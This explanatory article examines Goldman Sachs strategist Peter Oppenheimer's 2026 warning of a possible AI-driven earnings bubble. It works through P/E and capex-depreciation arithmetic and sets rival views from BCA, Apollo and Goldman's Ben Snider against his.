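# Peter Oppenheimer's warning that AI may be producing an earnings bubble

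## What Peter Oppenheimer wrote in August 2026

On 3 August 2026 Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and his team wrote in a research note for investors that across technology "there does not appear to be a valuation bubble", but that "there may be an earnings bubble". Investing.com's *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (2026) reported the note the same morning. Oppenheimer questioned whether technology companies' profits would last, while the usual argument about the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) is whether investors pay too much for each dollar of those profits. A few giant firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and the suppliers of that equipment were earning a great deal from it, but profits that depend on a burst of spending can shrink when it ends.

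As a strategist, Oppenheimer advises investors on which countries, industries and kinds of shares to hold, while other analysts cover individual companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman's top strategist warns stocks are flashing the same warning signs*, credits him with one good early call in 2024, when he thought US shares were getting too expensive and urged investors to spread their money abroad. European and Japanese markets then surged. It is too early to judge his November 2025 forecast that the S&P 500, the index of about 500 large US companies, would return 6.5% a year over the next decade, the worst of any major region.

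Goldman commits itself to little with the words "may be". It gives no probability, date or size of fall, so neither a collapse in profits nor another good year could show the sentence to be wrong. It is firmer in denying that prices have outrun profits. The note's next sentence is milder than the famous one and far from advice to sell: investors "have reflected these concerns and there is Value that is emerging", as quoted in Times of Oman's *Goldman Sachs sees no valuation bubble in technology* (2026). In other words, the market had already marked down some of these shares because of the concerns, and a few had become cheap enough to consider.

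Still, even a hedged warning from a bank has some value. When Goldman took up the question in 2025, Phillips wrote in *Goldman Sachs on bubble speculation* that analysts at firms that sell securities do not keep their jobs for long if they predict bubbles. That incentive could explain both why the phrase attracted attention and why Oppenheimer softened it.

### Two ways for a share price to be too high

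A company's earnings per share (EPS) is its yearly profit divided by its number of shares. Dividing the share price by EPS gives the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is how many dollars investors pay for one dollar of yearly profit. Professionals mostly use the forward P/E, which is based on the profit analysts expect over the next twelve months. A high forecast can therefore make the ratio look modest.

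Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The hyperscalers, the largest buyers of AI computing equipment, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook) and Oracle. A company's capex is revenue for its suppliers, so Microsoft's spending on chips contributes to chipmakers' profits.

By definition,

$$\text{price} = \text{P/E} \times \text{EPS}$$

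and a price can therefore be too high on account of either factor. In a valuation bubble, prices have risen far beyond what present or expected profits support, and P/E ratios are extreme. In an earnings bubble the profits are unsustainably high, and prices can fall a long way even from an ordinary P/E. Two invented firms show the difference.

| | EPS | P/E | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A before the boom | 10 | 20 | 200 |
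| Firm A at the peak | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Firm A when its P/E returns to 20 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Firm B before the boom | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Firm B at the peak | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Firm B when its EPS drops to 12 | 12 | 20 | 240 |

Firm A's profit stays the same, but investors come to pay three times as much for it. When they stop, the price falls by 67%. Anyone could have seen the danger by looking up the P/E. Firm B's profit triples, and its shares trade at 20 times earnings both at the start and at the top. When its EPS drops from 30 to 12, the price falls by 60%, even though investors still pay 20 times earnings. Someone who bought at 600 ended up having paid 50 times the earnings that lasted.

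The P/E would probably not stay at exactly 20. If the drop in profit frightened investors into paying only 15 times earnings, Firm B's shares would fall 70%, to 180. If they thought the drop was temporary and paid 30 times earnings, the shares would fall 40%, to 360. Firm B really did earn the 30, so the example doesn't require fraud or bad bookkeeping. But an investor at the peak needed to know how much of that 30 would last, and he could not have learned this from any ratio based on it.

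### From "not yet" to "may be"

In October 2025, ten months before the August note, Oppenheimer said AI was not yet in a bubble, mainly because profits were strong. He wrote that a bubble develops when the combined value of the companies behind an innovation exceeds the cash they are likely to generate. Axios' *Goldman Sachs says we're not in an AI bubble (yet)* (2025) lists the three traits he looked for: rapidly rising prices, extreme valuations, and growing risk to the financial system as companies and investors borrow more. Axios said the first two were present and the third was just starting to take shape, since some firms had begun to take on debt for their AI capex.

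The tick beside "extreme valuations" is hard to reconcile with what Oppenheimer wrote in 2025. In Goldman Sachs' *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025), he called valuations "increasingly stretched" but still short of the levels typical of earlier bubbles before they burst. (The S&P 500 then stood at 23 times forward earnings, according to Phillips.) He saw signs of excess, such as newly listed US companies gaining 30% on average on their first day of trading, the most since the technology bubble of the late 1990s. But established companies were paying for most of the investment out of their own cash. The biggest risk he named to his view was that "earnings disappoint" and investors begin to doubt that current returns can last, so he had already raised the August worry in 2025.

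In his outlook for 2026, Oppenheimer expected earnings growth to drive the year's returns more than rising valuations, Funds Society reported. Goldman Sachs quotes him as saying it is unusual for shares to suffer a large setback without a recession, even when valuations are high. An earnings bubble could cause such a setback, because if an industry's profits depend on a few customers' investment plans, they can fall even when the rest of the economy does not.

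On 4 March 2026, Oppenheimer was worried about prices. The equity risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safer assets, had fallen mostly back to its level before the 2008 financial crisis, and shares in every region of the world were expensive relative to their own history. A low premium leaves little cushion against bad news. He judged the risk of a correction, a limited fall in the market, to be high "given current valuations", but expected any such fall to be "a buying opportunity". He saw little danger of a long, deep decline because, Lichtenberg reports, analysts had raised their forecasts of global profits since January and households, companies and banks were in sound financial shape. Technology shares were a partial exception to the high prices, because one of their weakest stretches against other sectors in 50 years had just narrowed their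 valuation premium over other shares.

By the summer Oppenheimer had fitted all this into a longer history. He set out his reasoning in a June paper, *The Post Modern Cycle, Navigating the Capex Boom*, which Fortune (2026) covered, and again on 21 July in Goldman Sachs' *What the Capex Boom Means for Stock Investors* (2026). From the 1980s until the pandemic, interest rates mostly fell. A lower interest rate makes a future profit worth more today, so P/E ratios rose, and investors could do well merely by owning financial assets. Since the pandemic, inflation, government borrowing and geopolitical division have pushed up the cost of capital, which limits how far valuations can rise, so returns have to come from profit growth. The outlook for 2026 had already reached this conclusion, and the summer work added the mechanism and the role of capex in it. Goldman expected the biggest AI providers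 to spend about $755 billion on capex in 2026 and $920 billion in 2027. Oppenheimer cautioned that such capital-heavy businesses may take a long time to make a profit, which makes them harder to value.

When returns depend on profits, the main concern is how long the profits can last, and two of Oppenheimer's colleagues had said so before him. Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, who study the economy and markets at Goldman, wrote that the risk of a pure "valuation bubble" seemed lower than in the late 1990s, while the risk of an "earnings bubble" might be growing. Zhao Ying's *高盛再谈AI热潮现状*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, dates their report to 22 June, and Goldman Sachs published a summary, *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026), on 10 July. They also explained the risk more plainly than Oppenheimer did, writing that the investment boom is itself producing a substantial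 part of the profits that justify today's share prices, and that the market may be overestimating how long those profits will last beyond the next two or three years. Newspapers were using the phrase "earnings bubble" by then too, for instance in The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of 'earnings bubble'* (2026), published on 3 July, when analysts were forecasting a 25% rise in S&P 500 profits over the coming year.

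In the August note, Oppenheimer himself made a contrast that Goldman had already drawn. He supported it by noting that the P/E premium of the largest technology companies had shrunk and that their ten-year rate of profit growth was above the peaks of 2000. The note marked a larger change in his own thinking, because in October he had cited strong profits as evidence against a bubble, and in August he thought there might be a bubble in profits. The March warning does not contradict this, since it concerned shares in general, while the August sentence concerns technology, whose P/E had come down.

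### The week before the note

The note came out on a Monday, after several days in which the hyperscalers reported their results and their shares moved by amounts more usual for small companies. On Thursday 30 July, Microsoft closed more than 15% higher, its best day since 2008. The Standard's *Wall Street ends sharply higher lifted by soaring Microsoft* reports that this added $450 billion to its market value, the largest one-day gain by any company on Wall Street. (Some coverage gives 17% and nearly $500 billion, which are higher than the closing figures.) The same day, Meta fell 7.95% after its profit missed expectations, and Amazon rose more than 9% in after-hours trading after reporting its results, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026).

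Microsoft rose because its Azure cloud business had passed $100 billion in yearly revenue and it forecast faster growth than analysts expected. It had also spent less on capex than they expected, and it said it would keep generating cash through its new financial year. Reports of negative cash flow at Alphabet and Tesla had alarmed investors the week before. *Microsoft's best day in markets since 2008* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the AI trade as "pickier" in its headline. That seems right, because buyers wanted growth without open-ended spending. Chip shares also jumped that day, even though lower capex at a hyperscaler should mean lower sales for some of its suppliers.

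Oppenheimer also pointed out how widely the market's gains had spread. The ordinary S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a few very large ones can move the whole index. An equal-weighted version gives every company the same weight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*, reports from the note that the equal-weighted index had beaten the ordinary one by more than 7.3%, for the first time since 2009, but does not give the period. It cannot be the year to date, because BNY's *Is the Market Rally Broadening?* puts the equal-weighted index up 14% by early August and the ordinary one up 13.2%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

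Oppenheimer attributed the broadening to resilient economies, a pickup in mergers and a sharp reversal in the shares that had lately risen most. He called it "a healthy normalization" after years in which a few companies had dominated. The broadening was less complete than it appears from the equal-weighted figure. According to BNY, the S&P 500 without its technology and AI-linked companies had gained only 8%, so a fall in AI profits would still have hit the part of the market that had risen most.

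### Torsten Slok and the 60/40 portfolio

Also on 3 August, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a short note saying that "the 60/40 portfolio is broken". This portfolio holds 60% of an investor's money in shares and 40% in bonds, and for decades it was the standard choice for savers who wanted growth without too much risk. It works if bonds rise when shares fall. Bonds tend to rise in an ordinary recession because central banks cut interest rates, which makes older bonds with higher payments more valuable. When shares drop by 30%, the portfolio loses 14% if bonds gain 10%, but 22% if bonds also lose 10%.

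Slok argues in the note for Apollo (2026) that neither shares nor bonds respond to the business cycle any more. A small group of AI companies drives the return on shares, he says, and government finances drive the return on bonds, with US public debt on course for 175% of GDP. If the AI trade reverses, or if markets grow more worried about deficits, he expects shares and bonds to come under pressure together. Bond investors had some cause for worry that week, because the yield on 30-year US government bonds, which rises as their price falls, had reached a multi-decade high near 5.24% on 30 July, by Xinhua's figures.

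The argument is stronger for deficits than for AI. Alarm about government debt would push interest rates up, and higher rates hurt bonds directly and shares through their valuations. It is less clear why bonds should fall if the AI trade reverses. Lichtenberg recounts that Slok argued in May that borrowing by the hyperscalers was pushing up medium-term interest rates. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, they would borrow less, which ought to help bonds, and a slump in investment would give the central bank a reason to cut rates. The 40% of a saver's portfolio held in bonds might therefore still offset some of the losses on shares if an earnings bubble burst.

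### Did Wall Street's bulls admit anything?

Fortune put the two notes together under the headline that Wall Street's bulls "are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real". Neither note supports that headline. Oppenheimer wrote that there *may* be an earnings bubble, and in the same note he welcomed the spread of gains to other shares and saw value emerging. Slok did not use the word "earnings" or "bubble" in his note. He wrote about AI concentration and public debt, and his view is compatible with believing that all AI profits are safe.

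"Bulls" is also a loose description. It fits Goldman as a firm better than it fits Oppenheimer, who in November had predicted a poor decade for US shares and in March had warned of a correction. Lichtenberg himself traces Slok's pessimism about interest rates to at least 2023. The worry about an earnings bubble predates August, since Wilson and Chang had written about it in June. Goldman did not settle on the idea afterwards. On 18 September, International Business Times' *There Is Talk In The Markets About An 'Earnings Bubble.'* (2026) reported that a team under Ben Snider, another Goldman strategist, thought the worries overblown and expected profit growth to slow but not collapse.

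The headline is right about one thing: Goldman's chief global equity strategist was now making an argument that had mostly come from outside the big banks. In the same note, he also conceded the bulls' favourite point, that technology shares were no longer especially expensive relative to their profits. Rising profits can undermine a sceptic's claim that the P/E is too high, but they don't weaken Oppenheimer's argument, which makes it harder to dismiss and also harder to test.

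## The case that the bubble is in earnings

Others made this argument before Oppenheimer. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) that on valuation alone "there's an argument that the bubble has burst". He worried more about whether AI companies could sustain their soaring profits. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, made the case most bluntly. In a late-May report, *Earnings Bubbles Are Still Bubbles*, he argued that AI is mainly an earnings bubble and will burst as all bubbles do. BCA Research added that its indicators of AI demand did not suggest this was imminent.

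Oppenheimer's August note has better evidence on share prices, but Berezin and several others explain more fully where the profits come from and why they might not last.

### Profits have outgrown prices

From 2017 the five largest US companies by market value traded at a higher forward P/E than the other 495 in the S&P 500. Oppenheimer's team wrote that this premium had "almost disappeared" by August 2026, according to Investing.com. The premium on software shares had fallen much further. Around 2000, investors paid nearly 200% more for a dollar of software profit than for a dollar of the average company's profit, and by August they paid about 20% more. If the average company trades at 20 times earnings, that is a drop from almost 60 times to 24. The technology sector's valuation was back in line with its historical average.

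P/Es also fell after 2000, but because share prices collapsed. This time prices fell only modestly and profits kept growing. In 2026 information technology had both the fastest earnings growth of any sector and the largest fall in P/E, so anyone watching for a repeat of 2000 would have seen the usual warning sign, a high P/E, weaken.

Some of these comparisons make the giants look less expensive than they are. A premium can disappear because other shares have become more expensive, and to some extent they have. In August, industrial companies had the highest valuation of any sector in the world, above their 20-year range, and Goldman Sachs linked the revival of such "old economy" shares to a capex boom that had spread beyond technology. According to Goldman, software valuations fell as investors sold the shares at the start of 2026 for fear that AI would disrupt established software companies.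 That fear has no bearing on how long chipmakers' profits will last.

Even so, P/Es fell for hardware and chip shares as well as software, although hardware and chip profits were growing strongly, Times of Oman reports. Goldman's explanation was that these businesses are cyclical and investors doubted their profits would last. The evidence supports Oppenheimer's view that technology is not in a valuation bubble, but it does not show that the US market as a whole is cheap.

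### The growth that share prices imply

Goldman also estimated how much growth investors must expect for today's prices to make sense. It used the one-stage dividend discount model, the simplest formula for the job. In this model a share is worth the dividends it will pay, and a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar now. Suppose next year's dividend is $D$, dividends then grow at a constant rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a yearly return of $r$. The price is

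$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

and rearranging gives the implied growth rate:

$$g = r - \frac{D}{P}$$

If a share costs 100 and will pay a dividend of 2 next year, and investors require a return of 8%, the implied growth is 8% − 2%, or 6% a year. If the price doubles to 200 and the dividend stays at 2, implied growth rises only to 7%. Raising the required return from 8% to 9% also lifts implied growth to 7%, even if the price stays at 100. Nobody can observe the required return directly, so any estimate of implied growth depends heavily on the analyst's assumption about it.

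Goldman found that the growth implied by technology shares had risen while their P/Es fell, which looks odd. The dividend is a share of profit (the payout), so the formula becomes

$$g = r - \frac{\text{payout}}{\text{P/E}}$$

A company that pays out half its profit and trades at 25 times earnings yields 2%. At 20 times earnings it yields 2.5%, and implied growth falls by half a point if the required return stays the same. For implied growth to rise, investors must be demanding a higher return or companies must be paying out less. Both are plausible, since Oppenheimer had been arguing for months that the cost of capital had gone up, and the hyperscalers were building data centres with cash they might otherwise have paid to shareholders. Press accounts of the note give neither the required return nor the payout, so the rise in implied growth may have little to do with investors becoming more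 excited about AI.

Goldman took some comfort from the level of implied growth, which remained well below its peak in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. But the formula starts from the current dividend, which an earnings bubble inflates. Firm B, from the earlier table, trades at 600 on peak EPS of 30. If it pays out half its profit and investors require an 8% return, implied growth is 5.5%. If the dividend were based on the EPS of 12 that turned out to last, it would be 6 and implied growth would be 7%, faster than almost any rich economy grows for long. Temporary profits therefore make investors' expectations look more modest than they are. The model also assumes a single growth rate, so it cannot describe a company whose profits jump for three years and then shrink, which is the pattern that worried Oppenheimer.

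### Ten years of growth, past or forecast?

Goldman reported, in addition to the implied rate, that the technology sector's ten-year compound growth in earnings had "accelerated well beyond the 2000 peaks". This almost certainly refers to the past ten years rather than the next ten, though news reports leave some doubt. Lichtenberg reads it as growth that companies have already achieved, measured over a rolling ten-year window, and Times of Oman's account uses the word "forward" only for the implied rate.

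Fast earnings growth is weak evidence of a bubble on its own, because successful industries also grow fast. The measured growth rate also depends heavily on the final year. If EPS rises from 10 to 40 in ten years, the compound growth rate is $(40/10)^{1/10} - 1$, or 14.9% a year. If 15 of that final 40 comes from a temporary burst of orders, the growth rate without it is 9.6%. Goldman's figure shows that profits are unusually high relative to a decade ago, but not how much of the increase will last.

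Earnings forecasts were also high. Fortune (2026) reported that Owen Lamont of the fund manager Acadian pointed out in June that expected long-term earnings growth for the S&P 500 had reached 20.2% a year, above the 18.6% of 2000. He drew on research suggesting that shareholders would be disappointed over the next five years, as they were after the technology bubble.

Growth of 20.2% a year for five years would multiply profits by 2.5. The economy, growing by perhaps 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, would be only 1.3 times as large. US companies' domestic profits were already 12.2% of national income in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share since the early 1950s, according to Axios' *Why U.S. corporate profits are surging* (2026). If those profits grew at the forecast rate, their share would nearly double, to about 24%. The forecast leaves very little room for disappointment,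 but it is not impossible, because the S&P 500 companies earn a lot abroad and could outgrow other US firms.

### Sellers count the profit before buyers count the cost

James Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he thinks are overvalued, attributes the surge in forecasts to "the profits magic of capital spending booms". Bedingfield's *Investment perspectives* starts from that line. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker counts the sale as revenue at once, while the hyperscaler records the chips as an asset and deducts their cost from its profit over several years, as depreciation. An investor who owns the whole index owns both companies, and for a while the purchase raises their combined profit, even if no customer has yet paid for any AI.

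Suppose the buyers spend 100 every year on equipment that lasts five years, and the sellers keep 60 of each 100 as profit. Each purchase adds 20 a year to the buyers' depreciation.

| Year | Buyers' spending | Sellers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
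| 5 | 100 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

A profit of 40 turns into a loss of 40 even though spending never falls and nobody cheats. The loss then stays at 40, because each year's new equipment replaces equipment that the buyers have fully written off. In cash, the two groups together lose 40 each year, which is what the sellers pay their staff and outside suppliers. Over the five years they lose 200 in cash, while their accounts show a total profit of zero. The difference is the 200 of equipment cost that the buyers have not yet charged against profit, and the equipment is worth that much only if it can earn it back.

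Revenue from AI can fill the gap. To hold combined profit at 40, the buyers would need AI revenue of 20 in the second year, 40 in the third and 80 by the fifth, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. If their customers are companies in the same index, that revenue is a cost to those companies, and total profit rises only if AI saves or earns them more than they pay. Bedingfield, a portfolio manager at Quay Global Investors, similarly writes that AI has to be profitable for its users as well as for AI companies.

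Faster spending growth can also delay the fall in profit. If the buyers double their spending every year, from 100 in the first year to 1,600 in the fifth, combined profit climbs from 40 to 340 with no AI revenue. If they then hold spending at 1,600, combined profit drops to 40 in the sixth year and becomes a loss of 240 in the seventh. With these margins and asset lives, spending would have to grow by about 35% a year indefinitely to keep combined profit above zero. Goldman's forecasts for the biggest AI providers imply spending growth of 22% in 2027. Real hyperscalers have AI revenue, and many of their assets last longer than five years, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

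Sebastian Raedler's team of strategists at Bank of America sees this sequence in many past investment booms, according to Goldstein's *Bank of America strategists see a different historical parallel*: scarce capacity produces high margins at first, then supply grows, prices weaken and depreciation catches up. Berezin has estimated that the hyperscalers will hold about $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030, Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble* reports. Spread evenly over five years, depreciation on those assets would be about $400 billion a year, though analysts disagree about how long the equipment lasts.

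Dhaval Joshi, who used to work at BCA, partly disagrees with Berezin and prefers the term "profit margin bubble" (Fortune, 2026). A margin is the share of sales that a company keeps as profit. The distinction matters because competition among chipmakers could shrink their margins even if the hyperscalers bought as many chips as before. The chipmakers would then earn less, but the hyperscalers would pay less for equipment and have less depreciation to charge later.

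### The profits equation for a whole economy

Michał Kalecki, a Polish economist, and Jerome Levy, an American businessman, separately worked out in the early twentieth century where the profits of a whole economy come from. The Kalecki–Levy equation starts from an accounting fact: a country's net investment, meaning its spending on new long-lived assets minus depreciation, equals the total saving that pays for it. Companies, households, the government and foreigners do the saving. What companies save is their after-tax profit minus the dividends they pay, so

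$$\text{profits} = \text{net investment} + \text{dividends} - \text{household saving} + \text{government deficit} - \text{foreign saving}$$

| Term | Why it raises or lowers profits |
|---|---|
| Net investment (+) | Sellers of new assets receive income now, while buyers charge the cost over years |
| Dividends (+) | Companies pay them out of profit, so they are not a cost, and shareholders can spend them on companies' products |
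| Household saving (−) | Wages are a cost to companies, and the part that workers save does not come back as sales |
| Government deficit (+) | The government pays out more than it collects in tax, and the extra money supports sales |
| Foreign saving (−) | A country that buys more abroad than it sells there sends part of its spending to foreign companies |

This equation applies to the example of buyers and sellers. Net investment is 80 in the first year, then 60, 40, 20 and 0, as depreciation rises to match spending. The combined profit in the table is 40 lower than net investment each year because the sellers' staff and suppliers receive 40 and spend none of it with the two groups. If all that money returned to companies somewhere in the economy, total profits would equal net investment, and steady capex would still contribute nothing to them by the fifth year.

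Headline capex overstates the boost to US profits because only *net* investment counts. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, argues in Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) that under plausible assumptions more than half of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex replaces obsolete hardware. The firm uses a Bloomberg estimate that this capex will total $650 billion, about 2% of US GDP, so net investment would be less than 1% of GDP. Imports reduce the effect on US profits further. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, net investment rises, but so does foreign saving, and their effects on profits cancel except for whatever an American designer or supplier earns on the sale.

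On those figures, the hyperscalers' net investment is small compared with domestic profits of about 12% of national income. The government deficit, which Bedingfield puts at roughly 5% of GDP, is a much larger term in the equation. Roberts's *Global profits* quotes the investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma, who attributes over half of corporate profits to deficits and says that share has doubled since the dot-com era. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, similarly warned in the spring that markets were mistaking a "sugar high" from $10 trillion to $12 trillion of deficit spending for organic strength. The equation therefore only modestly supports the idea that AI capex is holding up profits across the economy. It better supports the narrower claim about technology, since a few suppliers collect most of the money.

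The equation also can't forecast anything, as Bedingfield concedes, because a forecaster would first have to predict every term in it. A $100 billion cut in AI capex would lower profits by $100 billion only if nothing else changed. In practice, chip imports would fall too, and a weaker economy would widen the government deficit. The equation holds whether investment produces profits or high profits encourage companies to invest, so it can't be used to determine which causes the other. It also uses the national accounts measure of profits, which differs from S&P 500 EPS.

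Bedingfield also rejects the word "magic". Building a much-needed house creates income for the builders and a lasting asset for the owner, and both are real. Problems arise when assets fail to earn an adequate return and their owners have to write them down. An investment boom can therefore produce sound profits, and whether this one does depends on what the data centres earn.

Raedler's team offers a more hopeful reading of the high forecasts. Analysts expected record margins of 12% even for companies outside technology, and investors may be betting that AI will replace costly labour across the economy. In a similar episode after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the profit share of GDP rose from 5–8% to 10–12%. Profits of that kind could last for many years. The team doubts this reading because the forecasts are far higher than surveys of business activity would normally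 support.

### Why cyclical companies look cheapest at the top

Nicholas Molodovsky, an American financial analyst, explained in the 1950s why the P/E misleads investors in cyclical companies, whose profits swing between good years and bad. A memory-chip maker, for example, might earn 18 a share in a good year, 2 in a bad one and 10 on average. Investors might reasonably pay 15 times the average, or 150. At that price, the shares look like a bargain at the top of the cycle, when they trade at about 8 times earnings, and very expensive at the bottom, when they trade at 75 times earnings. Analysts call this the Molodovsky effect.

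Goldman applied the same reasoning to AI in its June study. According to Zhao's report on the study, cyclical and commodity companies often look cheap when business is best, because the profit in the denominator of their P/E ratio is too high. Berezin's examples are property developers and banks before the 2008 financial crisis, whose P/Es seemed low but relied on a surge in profits that could not last, according to BlockBeats' *BCA Chief Discusses AI Bubble Peak* (2026). Lichtenberg adds the companies that prospered when people worked from home during the pandemic.

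Goldman finds that technology trades in line with its historical average P/E, which suggests that investors expect most of the sector's profits to last. If they believed that profits were near a peak, they would pay a below-average multiple. But where chip shares trade well below their usual P/E, investors have already allowed for some decline, and the case for a bubble is weaker.

### Knowing when it ends

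Berezin warns investors not to wait for analysts to lower their forecasts before selling. In past cycles, he says, share prices often peaked months before forward EPS began to fall, so investors who waited took severe losses. He prefers to watch demand for AI. Chip sales growth was still accelerating in May, and he saw no sign that this was about to end.

Lichtenberg cites IBM as proof that analysts react late. IBM's shares fell 25% on 14 July after revenue came in 3.7% below expectations, and Bank of America and UBS trimmed their estimates only afterwards. The example is weak evidence because the shares and the estimates both responded to the same surprise, whereas Berezin's claim is about slow declines over months, in which investors begin to doubt profits that analysts still expect.

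The thesis is awkward to act on, even at Berezin's own firm. BCA upgraded shares in May, Fortune reports, the same month Berezin called AI a bubble. Arthur Budaghyan, another BCA strategist, warns in *AI Capex* that the spending already rivals that of past bubbles and threatens the hyperscalers' future returns, yet he recommends owning chipmakers and betting against hyperscalers. That trade can make money while spending holds up because, as in the worked example, the sellers earn 60 every year and the buyers' depreciation keeps rising. But if the hyperscalers respond by cutting their orders, the chipmakers' profits fall first.

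The damage could also spread beyond shareholders. Pramanik argues in *The Earnings Bubble Risk* that an earnings bubble is more dangerous for the economy than a valuation bubble, because its end could leave excess capacity and weaker investment as well as lower share prices. Lower share prices make households feel poorer and spend less. The argument is plausible for AI, where high profits have come with a great deal of construction, but it is less convincing as a general rule, since the valuation bubble of the late 1990s also left a glut of equipment.

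## The case that profits will slow but not collapse

On 18 September 2026, about six weeks after Oppenheimer's note, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, and his team wrote that fears of an earnings bubble were overblown. S&P 500 profits had grown by about 30% in each of the year's first two quarters, among the fastest rates on record, according to 金融界's *高盛策略师淡化美企“盈利泡沫”担忧 料标普500指数一年内升至8,700点* (2026). That pace suggests profits may be unsustainably high, but the team expected growth to fade over several years. It set a twelve-month target of 8,700 for the index, a gain of 14%, and expected most of the gain to come from higher profits.

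Press accounts conflict on how much profit growth would slow. International Business Times, citing Bloomberg, says Snider's team forecasts growth of 19% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, but these are probably not Goldman's own numbers. 金融界's *高盛策略师警告，AI投资热对美股盈利推动明年将逐步减弱，2026年标普500近半数利润增长源于此* (2026) gives 11% for each year, which takes EPS to $415 and then $460. In November, EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026) also gave 11% for 2027, after 36% in 2026. The dollar amounts fit the lower figures, since EPS was $275 in 2025 and growth of 36% and then 11% takes it to $374 and then $415.

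The higher pair of figures may be the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts. If so, and if both pairs start from the same 2026 profits, Goldman's profit forecast was about 7% below the consensus for 2027 and about 12% below it for 2028. Goldman would then have been telling clients both that profits would hold up and that analysts expected too much. With the lower pair's profit growth of 11%, the index would make the targeted 14% gain only if the P/E also rose by about 3%.

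### Why slower spending growth need not mean lower profits

Investors in the late 1990s bid up shares on profits they hoped for in the distant future. Snider argued in the Financial Times in June that share prices were now rising along with profits, as Zhao recounts in *高盛：盈利驱动而非估值泡沫，美股上涨有基本面支撑*. The S&P 500 had gained about 10% since January while forecasts of the next twelve months' earnings had risen 15%, so the forward P/E had fallen from 22 to 21. Profits also grew beyond the largest companies. A few chipmakers can lift the index's total profit, but they have little effect on the median company, the one in the middle when all are ranked by growth. Its first-quarter profit rose 14%, the best quarter in more than a decade apart from the periods after the 2018 tax cuts and the pandemic reopening.

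Most of the suppliers' profit is also money that customers have paid or owe for delivered equipment. In January analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $540 billion on capex in 2026, or 75% of their cash flows, according to Webull's *Goldman's 2026 Call*. That implies cash flows of about $720 billion, less than the $754 billion of capex expected by late May. Unless cash flows had also grown, the hyperscalers had to borrow some of the money. A chipmaker earns the same profit whether or not its customer borrows to pay, but the customer can't keep borrowing more every year indefinitely.

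Not all of the reported growth came from sales, however. wallstreetONLINE's *Gewinnfeuerwerk an der Wall Street* (2026) puts second-quarter EPS growth at 51%, compared with 30% in other accounts, and reports that Goldman warned of special effects, including some from companies' stakes in other firms. A company can book a gain on such a stake without receiving any cash, so the lower figure is the better guide to how business was going.

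Snider's forecast of a slowdown follows from the capex plans. According to Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026), published on 28 May, analysts expected the largest hyperscalers to spend 83% more in 2026 than in 2025, and then $905 billion in 2027. Spending would therefore rise by about $342 billion in 2026 and $151 billion in 2027. Suppliers' sales would still grow in 2027, but by less than half as much as in 2026. If suppliers kept their margins, their profits could keep rising, but much more slowly.

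Depreciation is the other drag on profit growth. In the earlier example of buyers and sellers, it reduced combined profit even when spending held steady, so Snider's forecast relies on other sources of growth to offset it. He expects demand for computing to keep rising through 2027 as customers process more tokens, the small units of text that AI models work with. He also counts on a resilient economy, and in September US output was on course to grow at a rate above 3% in the third quarter. Goldman's May forecast added 0.4 percentage points to profit growth in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027 for productivity gains from AI. He also expected higher energy costs and the fading effect of tax cuts to hold back profit growth.

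The productivity gains matter more than their small share of the forecast suggests. Snider wrote in May that returns on AI investment will "ultimately" require users to become productive enough to justify what they pay. Goldman found that only 11% of companies had put a number on the productivity gains from a specific use of AI, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher*. Adoption was still at an early stage, which leaves room for growth but also means that the hyperscalers were building well before most customers could show such gains.

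A sudden cut in capex would do more damage than a gradual slowdown. In an interview that 财联社's *高盛反驳AI泡沫3大担忧* (2026) reported on 2 July, Snider described how one might start. A disappointed hyperscaler would reduce its spending plans, investors would reward it, and the others would follow. He thought the risk was small because growing AI spending should keep driving the trade, but that mostly restates his forecast. Microsoft's shares jumped four weeks later, probably mainly because of faster cloud growth, but its capex was also lower than expected, so the jump can't have discouraged other hyperscalers from spending less.

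### Forecasts that kept rising

Analysts had been wrong before when they expected AI spending to slow. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 they expected capex growth to slow late that year or in 2026, even as companies kept raising their plans. The forecast for 2026 capex then rose 40%, from $540 billion in January to $754 billion in May. Snider wrote that analysts had been "too conservative during each of the past three years" and that they might be surprised again in 2027.

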